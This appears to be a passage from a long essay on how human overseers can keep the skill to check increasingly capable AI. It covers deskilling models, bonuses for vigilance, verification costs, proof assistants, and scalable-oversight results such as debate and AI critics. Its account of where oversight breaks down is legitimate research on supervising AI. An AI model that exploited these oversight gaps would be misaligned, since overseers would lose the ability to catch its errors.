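Sometimes a better checker makes skill more valuable. If staff may wrongly reject only 1% of good work, they need a lot of evidence before they object to anything, so people with little evidence catch almost nothing. Suppose they start with 0.5 units of evidence in total. One more unit of skill then raises detection from 5% to 14%, a gain of about 8 points. If a poor checker has already added a unit of evidence, the same extra skill raises detection from 14% to 23%, a gain of about 9 points.

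This exception arises only when the limit on false alarms is stricter than about 2.3% and people are catching fewer than half of the errors. Gan and Gan prove that once untrained people can catch half of the errors with a checker, improving the checker further reduces investment in skill, so the exception mostly concerns poor checkers.

The formula adds the evidence from people to the evidence from the machine, so it may not cover a more important exception. Some tools produce evidence that only an expert can interpret. A program that flags an odd pattern in a company's accounts may be useless to a beginner but very useful to an experienced auditor, which would give the firm a reason to keep the auditor in practice.

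### Capability and reliability

In Gan and Gan's model, people contribute something even while the checker works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies workers who contribute nothing while the AI works, because it is better than they are. Every task such a worker does herself lowers the firm's output today. The firm lets her practise only because it will need her when the AI fails.

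Suppose the AI does 90 of every 100 tasks correctly when it works, and practice would raise the number a worker can do correctly without it from 50 to 60. If the AI is down a fifth of the time, practice adds an average of two correct tasks per hundred. That gain stays the same if a new version does 99 tasks correctly but is down just as often, and it falls to a fifth of a task if the new version is down only one time in fifty. In this model, a firm whose workers can't leave cuts back on practice when it expects the AI to be down less often, regardless of how capable the AI will be.

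Greater reliability also makes skill harder to maintain. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn by staying involved in the work and handling the AI's failures, and that they forget when they leave the work to the AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which builds on their model, calls the result a reliability paradox. To keep her skill steady, a worker has to stay involved in a share of cases equal to

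*forgetting rate* ÷ (*learning rate* × *AI failure rate* + *forgetting rate*).

If an overseer learns from failures five times as fast as she forgets, she must stay involved in 50% of cases when the AI fails 20% of the time, 80% when it fails 5% of the time and 95% when it fails 1% of the time. *The Institutional Window* puts the figure for radiologists above 90%. A department that followed this rule would get very little use out of its AI.

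These numbers depend heavily on assuming that people learn nothing from checking correct answers. If a correct answer teaches even a fifth as much as a failure, the 95% falls to 49%. *The Institutional Window* shows that the paradox disappears completely only if both teach equally well, but a firm might accept 49% and refuse 95%. In Kessel and Wickens's small experiment, watching a system did little to help people who later had to steer it, which suggests that correct answers may teach much less than failures. Nobody seems to have measured the difference for expert work with AI.

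*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that when workers decide how hard to try, a more capable AI can lower average output if its reliability stays the same. Suppose a job needs ten units of work, and the worker does just enough to finish it when the AI is working. If the AI does five units, she does the other five. When it fails, one day in ten, only five units get done, so the average is 9.5. If a better AI does eight units, she does two, and the average falls to 9.2. Output falls in this extreme example because extra effort is worth nothing on the days when the AI works. The effect depends on the returns to extra work diminishing quickly, and it may not appear in jobs where more effort always improves the result.

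### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, study everyday output rather than emergencies. In their model, AI helps a worker through two channels. The help from the first doesn't depend on her skill, as when a language model fills in a standard report about as well for a new employee as for a senior partner. The help from the second grows with her skill, as when an experienced consultant gets better advice because she knows what to ask. The same language model can work mainly through either channel, depending on how the firm uses it.

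If *u* is how intensively she uses AI, from 0 to 1, and *S* is her skill, her output is

(1 − *u*)*S* + (*a* + *bS* − *cu*)*u*.

The first part is what she produces herself. In the second, *a* is the help that doesn't depend on skill, *b* is the help that does, and *c* reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first. She also practises less when she uses AI, so her skill drifts towards her full potential multiplied by 1 − *u*. If she uses AI for half of her work, she ends up with half the skill she could have had.

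An example shows why a manager might knowingly let a worker's skill decline. In it, the worker starts at her full potential of 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1. Skill adjusts at 30% a year, and the manager discounts the future at 10% a year. The best choice of *u* is then 12.5%. Output immediately rises by 11%, then declines as her skill fades. It drops below its original level after about seven years and eventually settles 1.6% below it. But the early gains are discounted less than the later losses, so the total discounted value is 1.6% higher than without AI.

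A worker who made this choice for herself could not be worse off overall, because she could have refused to use AI. She can be worse off when a manager makes it for her. A manager who expects to stay about three years might discount the future at 33% a year. In the same example, he would set *u* at 26%, which would leave the worker 0.3% worse off than without AI, judged by her own 10% discount rate. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. In one of their own examples, where AI helps skilled workers more, the three-year manager's choice leaves the worker at 75% of her potential skill, while a worker planning a ten-year career would have kept 86%.

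The trap also affects workers whose skill is valuable outside the firm, for instance in finding another job. Their employer has no reason to count that value.

The loss of 0.3% is tiny. The model also assumes that the worker's welfare depends on her output, but an employee on a fixed salary might not share in the early gains or suffer the later losses. Output may understate what the organisation loses, however, because skill in this model means producing more work, with no special value placed on noticing a rare and dangerous mistake.

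If AI helps unskilled workers much more than skilled ones, the workforce can split permanently into skilled and unskilled groups. Beginners use AI heavily, learn little and so rely on it even more, while experienced colleagues use it sparingly and keep improving. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, where the maximum skill is 5, workers who start below 1.67 end up with no skill and those who start above it reach 5. The threshold is higher when the manager is less patient, so more workers fall below it. Such a firm could have excellent checkers for years but nobody to replace them.

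### Workers who can leave

A worker who sees her skill fading may look for a job that preserves it. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second, identical firm to their model. Both firms pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, so they compete for workers through the practice they offer.

This changes who gets the practice. A firm that wants workers only as a fallback gives practice mainly to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and bringing them up to an adequate level is cheap. A firm that wants to attract workers gives it mainly to more skilled people, whose abilities are just below the AI's. Little output is lost when they do the work themselves, and extra skill raises their future pay the most. In an active job market, the least skilled workers, who most need practice, may therefore get less of it.

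Singh and colleagues assume that people learn more when the AI is further ahead of them, so a more capable AI lets a firm offer a job that builds more skill. Greater reliability can increase or reduce the practice a firm offers, which peaks in their illustration when the AI fails about half the time. Few firms would tolerate an AI that fails that often, so for the systems they do use, greater reliability probably still means less practice.

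Competition for workers doesn't always lead firms to maintain skill because, as Becker's argument about training implies, a firm that builds skill may lose it to a rival. If workers don't care much about the skill a job builds, firms that can lose them offer no more practice than a firm that can't, and usually less. In one of the paper's examples, one firm trains its workers and the other earns about 4% more by free-riding on the skill they bring when they move. The example depends on a very unreliable AI, which fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later.

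### Paying people to stay alert

Even if an organisation keeps its reviewers skilled, it still has to get them to look carefully, and it usually can't see whether they do. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analysed this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox, as Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes.

Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $3 and catches 80% of the AI's errors, while clicking "approve" takes no effort and catches none. Her employer pays her a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a careful check raises her chance of the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $37.50 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus must be at least $375, and at 0.1% it must be at least $3,750. Since nearly all outputs are then correct, the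 employer pays this bonus nearly every time to get $3 worth of effort.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people careful grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, however the bonuses are designed. But the cost may grow much more slowly than in the example. For simple bonuses, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the minimum cost they derive tenfold. For accuracy-based pay in general, and workers who care only about their average pay, the minimum rises by only 50%, though the actual cost could be higher.

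The paradox also assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If the employer could fine the reviewer $375 for each error she missed, a careful reviewer working with the 1% system would pay the fine about once in 500 outputs, or 75 cents per output on average. The employer could add that amount to her wages. Malpractice liability gives doctors a somewhat similar incentive, but few office workers would accept a contract with such fines.

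Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the employer puts a false AI answer into 5% of tasks and pays the reviewer $75 for each one she catches, a careful check earns her $3 on average, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. This works only if the planted errors look like real ones, because otherwise reviewers could learn to spot them and approve everything else without checking.

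According to Wharton, a firm that finds vigilance too expensive may put off adopting the AI, rely on it without human checks, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, offers some evidence for the last idea. Recruiters who received lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, though the more experienced recruiters accounted for this effect. Lower-quality AI also makes more mistakes. Wharton suggests that firms would do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

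### When other people bear the harm

In Gan and Gan's main illustration, the organisation bears all the harm its errors cause, but many organisations don't. When a software company misses a security flaw, for example, its customers may bear most of the loss. If an organisation with the medium checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it, and when the checker first fails, it catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. If it bears less than about 3% of the harm, it never invests in skill.

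Stricter liability would correct this kind of underinvestment, but it wouldn't change the earlier result for the strong checker, where the organisation already paid for every error and still let detection fall to 21.5%.

An organisation also has little reason to count the knowledge its people would have passed on to others. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this loss for a whole society. Suppose an engineer tracks down a rare bug to repair her own system and learns something that would help other engineers. If AI gives her the repair directly, she has less reason to investigate, and the others never get the lesson. The paper cites evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell because people asked AI instead.

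In their model, people need general knowledge to use advice about their own situation, and general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. More accurate AI advice helps each user straight away, but it also reduces the effort that replenishes general knowledge. As that knowledge shrinks, people have even less reason to make an effort. Beyond a certain accuracy, making the advice more accurate leaves society worse off. In the worst case, general knowledge falls to zero, which they call knowledge collapse.

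The decline feeds on itself only if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. When little general knowledge is left, losing three quarters of it halves the reward for effort, but also cuts the effort needed to maintain the rest to a sixteenth. If halving the reward cuts effort to less than a sixteenth, people do too little to maintain what remains. This requires an elasticity above 4, meaning that a 1% drop in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the actual elasticity. If it is lower, better AI still erodes general knowledge but doesn't set off a decline to zero.

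Their main model also assumes that AI gives only advice about particular situations and adds nothing to general knowledge. That is hard to accept when, as they mention, AI has helped scientists design new proteins. They also consider AI that generates its own knowledge, and find that general knowledge then settles above zero. Another weakness is that people in the main model contribute to general knowledge only as a by-product of solving their own problems, while real societies also pay researchers and teachers to produce and spread it. The model is more convincing for informal knowledge that nobody is paid to write down, which may include much of what reviewers learn about how AI systems go wrong.

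Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately limit the accuracy of AI advice to preserve people's reasons to learn. Making it easier to share what people discover seems a better remedy, since in their model it always raises welfare and doesn't require less accurate advice.

### Where the models disagree

In all these models, either people lose skill or knowledge when they stop practising, or they put in less effort when AI does more of the work. None of them needs anyone to be careless or mistaken about AI. But they don't agree on what happens if AI becomes more capable while failing just as often:

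| Model | Effect of a more capable AI |
|---|---|
| Gan and Gan | Less practice and training, unless the checker is poor |
| Singh and colleagues, workers can't leave | No effect on practice |
| Singh and colleagues, workers can leave | More practice for workers just below the AI's level |
| Caosun and Aral | Less practice, if the AI gets better at working without skilled help |
| Aouad and colleagues | Less effort |
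| Acemoglu and colleagues | Less effort to learn |

The first two rows differ because Gan and Gan's reviewers are useful while the AI works and the workers in the other model aren't. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined included both situations. As AI improves, a job could move from the first situation to the second. The employer might first cut practice because the checker had become so good, and later keep a little going only in case the AI failed.

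The most important number missing from these models is a measured rate at which experts lose skill. Gan and Gan's 15% a period and Caosun and Aral's 30% a year are only illustrations. Singh and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that AI erodes skill, but the Norwegian and Japanese studies didn't confirm its result. If experts forget slowly, an organisation could keep a good reserve with little practice. If they relearn quickly, it might need hardly any reserve, provided it could wait for them to catch up.

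Organisations also rarely know how often their AI will fail or for how long, because a reliable system gives them few failures to learn from. In the models, managers know these figures. They can also see skill fading and weigh the loss against the savings, which the accounting firm's managers couldn't have done.

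## What happens when the systems being checked outperform the checkers?

A radiologist who checks a program's reading of a chest X-ray could have read the X-ray herself. Pilots who monitor an automatic landing can also land the aircraft by hand, and endoscopists found adenomas for decades before programs began marking them. In these jobs, a person who stays skilled and pays attention can recognise many of the machine's mistakes.

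Keeping up their own skills may not be enough for people who check AI agents that write large programs or do research. Suppose an agent delivers 12,000 lines of code overnight, including a mathematical method that the engineer in charge has never seen. If she can carefully read 300 lines an hour, she needs a full working week to read it all, and the agent will deliver as much again the next night. Even then she may miss a mistake in the method, because she couldn't have done that part herself and a wrong formula looks much like a right one. Regular programming practice would help her catch ordinary bugs, but it wouldn't give her enough time to read all the code or teach her the unfamiliar mathematics.

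Bainbridge described a similar difficulty for plant operators, whose computers made decisions faster than anyone could follow. But a plant's computer did the same job for years, while AI systems keep taking on longer and harder tasks.

### Five years of training and almost seventeen doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The AI's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models can now complete software tasks that take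 a person several days.

A radiologist's residency takes about five years, long enough at this rate for AI time horizons to double almost 17 times. If the trend lasted that long, which this arithmetic doesn't predict, time horizons would grow about a hundred-thousand-fold while one doctor trained. An AI that can now do a week's work would end up doing tasks that take one person about 2,000 years, and nobody could time a person on a test like that. METR also tests mostly software tasks, so these figures don't apply directly to reading scans.

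Even much slower progress would be fast compared with human training. METR (2026) reports an original estimate that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, they would still grow about 380-fold during a residency.

This matters for oversight because longer tasks usually take longer to check. Suppose checking work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, so a 30-hour task takes three hours to check. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, so a year later the AI could complete a 300-hour task, which would take 30 hours to check. Practice alone won't make the overseer ten times faster, as they would need to be to check it in three hours.

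The doubling time seems fairly solid for the kind of task METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress. It would matter more if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, because then the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

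As of January 2026, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the human times in the newest set are also mostly estimates. Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

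Whether the trend applies to ordinary work is much less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their employees gave to AI. Faisal reports that the time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam finds that the gap between real work and the tests is growing. If it were a constant delay, a factor of 33 would amount to about 18 months. If he is right, overseers have more time than METR's trend implies, and they get more practice, because an AI that fails at one in five short tasks makes plenty of mistakes for people to correct.

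AI also seems to be improving more slowly at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks like this, because it may come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. If so, AI is pulling ahead of people fastest where its work is easiest to check. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that researchers have the poorest measurements of the tasks where human oversight matters most.

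### When doing the work is cheap and checking it isn't

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated data keep reducing the cost of automation, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, people's capacity to verify becomes the scarce input that limits how much useful work the economy can get from AI.

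Suppose an expert whose time costs $100 an hour needs ten hours to write a report and one hour to check someone else's. A report that one expert writes and another checks costs $1,100, and checking accounts for 9% of that. If an AI can write the report for $5, the total falls to $105 and checking accounts for 95%, which makes it the obvious place to save money. Checking also becomes the bottleneck, because each expert can check only about 40 reports in a working week, however fast the AI writes.

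Catalini and his co-authors sort work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A few lines of code belong in the Safe Industrial Zone because a programmer can check them in seconds. A large program that took an agent a month to write may belong in the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms are tempted to use such work unchecked because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues fear a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output rises sharply but much of it isn't what anyone wanted.

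They also expect the supply of verifiers to shrink while the need for them grows. One reason is the loss of beginners' jobs. The other, which they call the Codifier's Curse, affects people who are already experts. When a senior lawyer corrects an AI's contracts, she produces examples that a developer can use to train the next version. Each correction may make sense for her because she is paid for it, but together the corrections help to replace her.

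The argument depends heavily on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. That fits the theory, but early models also couldn't do much else. If verifiers become scarce, firms will have a strong reason to find cheaper ways to verify. Catalini and colleagues recommend this themselves, along with simulated practice to train people faster. Their theory doesn't establish how far such tools can reduce the cost.

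### Engineers who build AI

AI companies were among the first to hand much of their own work to AI. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude, the company's AI, for about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may fade when Claude writes the code. One employee worried much more about being unable to supervise Claude than about losing the ability to work without it.

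Another engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a very talented junior might propose. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Some engineers said they used to get that experience by tracking down difficult bugs by hand. They learned how the whole system worked because they had to read a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant, whereas Claude goes straight to the bug.

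Other engineers weren't worried. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if necessary. A third objected that the idea of getting rusty assumes people will someday go back to coding as they did before AI. That may well be right about writing code, but someone who never writes code again may still need to recognise a dangerous solution.

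Some compared the change to earlier programming languages that took over tasks such as managing a computer's memory. Most engineers then lost their deep understanding of how that memory works, and few people now regret it. But those languages translate instructions by fixed rules, so engineers can usually trust the result without checking it. An AI agent has to infer what the engineer wants and is sometimes wrong.

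The study recorded what people thought about their skills but did not test those skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Anthropic also analysed 200,000 records of Claude's coding work. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of about 10 per session to 21, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People may have intervened less because Claude needed less correction or because they were checking less carefully.

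Code from AI agents can also be harder to review than code from people. In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' repairs to real software with reference repairs and found that the agents' repairs were consistently longer, even for agents that solved most of the problems. They also cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the biggest productivity gains from AI and the most trouble reviewing its work. These developers may therefore have the most reason to use an agent while being the least able to oversee it.

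Mitchell and colleagues describe how agents make reviewing even harder. The user has to pursue her own goal, follow the agent's plan and foresee what each action might do, all at once, while the agent repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Many users stop reading what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

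They also warn that poor oversight could make later AI systems worse. Developers often train models on people's feedback, so if tired users approve an agent's mistakes, the next model may learn to make more of them. Their position paper draws largely on research into older kinds of automation and on users' own accounts, so it is better evidence of how oversight could fail than of how often it does.

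### Judging which research is worth doing

Some AI companies hope to automate research on AI safety, in case other AI research becomes too fast for people to keep up. Somebody would then have to judge which of the AI's ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could make that judgement itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, filtered to favour judgements that the researchers felt strongly about.

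The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so in 77%. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may have been barely better than guessing.

The researchers themselves would also differ on nearly a quarter of the pairs, even though the test favours the clearer cases. The score measures agreement with the researchers, not whether they were right, because it doesn't take into account how the proposed research turns out. A model with better judgement than the researchers would still lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. So although TASTE can show that AI is worse than experts at this task, it can't show that AI has become better.

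Other tests have found weaknesses in AI's research judgement. *rTaste* (2026) gave AI agents a new paper and had them propose five cheap experiments, predict the results and choose the best one. Their predictions were better than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment they chose was better than the one they had listed first.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI's research proposals with papers that people went on to write. Reviewers judged the AI proposals that matched no human paper least likely to succeed, but individual judgements varied a lot. In one case, reviewers scored a real 2026 paper below two such AI proposals and thought it was the work of an AI. Human judgement is still the standard in this field, even though it is not very reliable.

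### Can AI check AI?

An AI checker can quickly read all 12,000 lines without getting bored. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise code, and it found more bugs than the people they had hired to review the code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Such checkers directly address the shortage of verifiers, because a firm can run as many copies as it likes.

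Catalini and colleagues object that using AI systems to check AI produces false confidence, because the systems tend to share blind spots. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors. If three checkers err independently, all three will miss an error only 0.8% of the time. But if half of the errors each one misses are errors that none of them can catch, three checkers will miss about 10.1% of errors, and a hundred will still miss 10%. A person who could catch half of those shared errors would help more than any number of extra checkers of the same kind.

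The size of the shared blind spot therefore matters most. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, point out that if a model has learned an error from its training data, it will repeat the error however many times it is asked the same question. The failure rates they cite come from older models and probably overstate the problem today. But better models could still share blind spots, since companies train them in similar ways on similar data. People share some of these blind spots too, because much of the data is human writing.

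Tests are another way to check code automatically. But if the same AI writes the program and the tests, a misunderstanding can get into both. Suppose a shop wants free delivery for orders of $50 or more, and the AI reads this as more than $50. It may then write a test that confirms the shop charges for delivery on a $50 order. Wang and colleagues argue that someone now has to check that the tests capture what the user wanted, which moves the work without necessarily reducing it. Tests save effort when a person sets out the requirements once and uses them to check many versions of the program.

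Outsiders often don't have enough material to check the work of AI systems that do research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The lack of this material hinders human and AI checkers alike, and developers could release it without any advance in AI.

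### Checking a proof without being able to find it

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding those two numbers would have taken years. Mathematicians can do something similar with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it, how long it is, or whether any living mathematician could have found it.

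Proof assistants are a counterexample to the claim that people can only oversee work they could have done themselves. Ding and colleagues rank them first among ways to verify AI research, followed by tests that run code and physical experiments, with human judgement and AI models' opinions near the bottom. They argue that AI has made its most trustworthy discoveries where something other than the model's own judgement decided what counted as correct. A proof assistant also shares no blind spots with the AI, because it only applies the rules of logic.

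But somebody still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the formal specification requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. A proof assistant would correctly accept a proof that the program meets its specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

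Noticing this requires understanding what sorting is for, but not knowing how to write proofs. The overseer also has less to read, because the specification is usually much shorter than the proof. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, formal proof can move a task out of the Runaway Risk Zone by making it affordable to verify.

It can't do this for tasks that nobody knows how to specify. An engineer can state exactly what a sorting program should do, but nobody has written a complete formal definition of good medical advice, or of an AI that never misleads its users. An AI could draft one, but then people would have to judge the draft. The same goes for predictions about AI systems that don't exist yet, which safety research often involves.

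People also have to decide whether to trust the checker. For Lean, this mainly means trusting a small core program and checking that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption. Outside mathematics, the decision can be much harder. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned its methods for identifying what it had made. The physical experiment did check the AI's work, but the check was only as good as the final measurement, and it took experts to see the weakness.

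### What scalable oversight still needs from people

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task, usually with help from other AI. In one approach, an AI critic points out possible mistakes, so the person can judge specific criticisms instead of searching the whole work. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that people can recognise a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed it out, and that defending a false claim is harder than exposing it.

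Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). Their judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the AI debaters could read and quote from it. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. When a weaker AI was the judge, debate raised its accuracy from 48% to 76%.

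These judges lacked information rather than ability, though, and could have answered the questions easily by reading the story. But more quotations won't help an engineer who can't follow a mathematical method. In another 2024 paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges that had less information than the debaters. The results were mixed when the judges had the same information but were less capable.

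*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability, using games between AI systems of different strengths. It considers a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, an advantage that would earn a chess player about ten points out of eleven. Even with the best chain of intermediate overseers, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. Simple games may be a poor guide to real oversight, and all these results come from models well behind today's. But they suggest that this kind of oversight works much better for some tasks than for others, and gets worse as the gap in ability grows.

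The skill people need depends on the oversight method. A judge in a debate has to follow an argument, weigh the evidence and resist a confident tone, but may not need to know the subject. Someone who works with an AI critic needs to know more. McAleese's critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of people and critics found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people contributed mainly by rejecting bad criticisms, which a reviewer who could no longer read code would have struggled to do.

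Researchers also need experts to find out whether scalable oversight works. To measure how often a judge is right, they need questions with known answers, so they can test non-experts on questions that experts have already settled, as in Khan's reading test. Once AI outperforms every expert at a task, experts can no longer supply those answers. Researchers could still use tasks whose answers eventually become known, such as forecasts, or plant errors in good work and count how many the overseers catch. But the planted errors have to be as subtle as the ones a more capable system would make, and experts who have kept in practice are probably the best people to create them.

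## Can the skill to oversee be kept up, and do rules require it?

In some industries, regulations set how much practice workers must get. In the United States, *Subpart F—Licenses* of the federal regulations (eCFR) requires nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to stay on active duty. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under a qualified operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before they can resume.

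Most shifts at a well-run plant are presumably quiet, so 56 or 60 hours a quarter may give an operator no practice at handling an emergency. The regulations therefore require operators to rehearse some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as control rods that won't move. They can use a simulator for whatever they don't do at the plant. They also take an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle of up to two years.

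Airline pilots have a lighter rule. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires at least three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, and they can do all of them in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

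The World Economic Forum article claims that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, but the airline rule doesn't require this. A similar rule for smaller commercial operators, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, at least requires the captain to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls", wording that the airline rule lacks.

### Do these minimums preserve skill?

Neither regulation explains how its numbers were chosen, and some evidence on pilots suggests that three landings are too few. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, long-haul first officers averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, and long-haul captains averaged about ten in 90 days. Both groups were well above the American minimum, yet they flew by hand less precisely than short-haul pilots, who made nearly 50 landings in the same time. The long-haul pilots' larger aircraft may explain some of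 the difference, and three landings may be enough to keep a pilot safe even if they are too few to keep hand flying precise.

A rule about landings also can't be expected to preserve other skills. The 747 pilots Casner and colleagues tested flew for American airlines, so they had presumably met the minimum. Many still failed to cope with a faulty instrument.

The best evidence that the frequency of practice matters comes from resuscitation training. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group gave excellent CPR, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group. The monthly group had only 26 people. Chest compressions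 are also a physical skill, and people seem to lose mental skills faster, so someone who checks an AI's reasoning might need to practise at least as often.

Requiring a minimum number of shifts or landings guarantees only the opportunity to practise. The reactor operators' annual test is probably better protection, because someone who has worked the shifts but lost the skill should fail it. Encouraging practice without measuring it protects skill even less than a minimum requirement does. The FAA recommended hand flying in 2013, and three years later auditors found that the agency couldn't tell how often pilots did it.

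### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum of either kind. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

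| | Reactor operators (US) | Airline pilots (US) | AI overseers (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | 56 or 60 hours a quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | No minimum |
| Regular test of skill | Every year | Yes | None specified |
| After a lapse | 40 supervised hours | Three supervised take-offs and landings | No rule |

A deployer could argue that "necessary competence" means competence today, not on the day it hired the overseer. That seems the natural reading, but the Act doesn't say how to check whether an overseer is still competent. The duty about automation bias is vaguer. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the overseer's working conditions cause the bias. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since teaching Skitka's students about it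 did not reduce their errors of omission.

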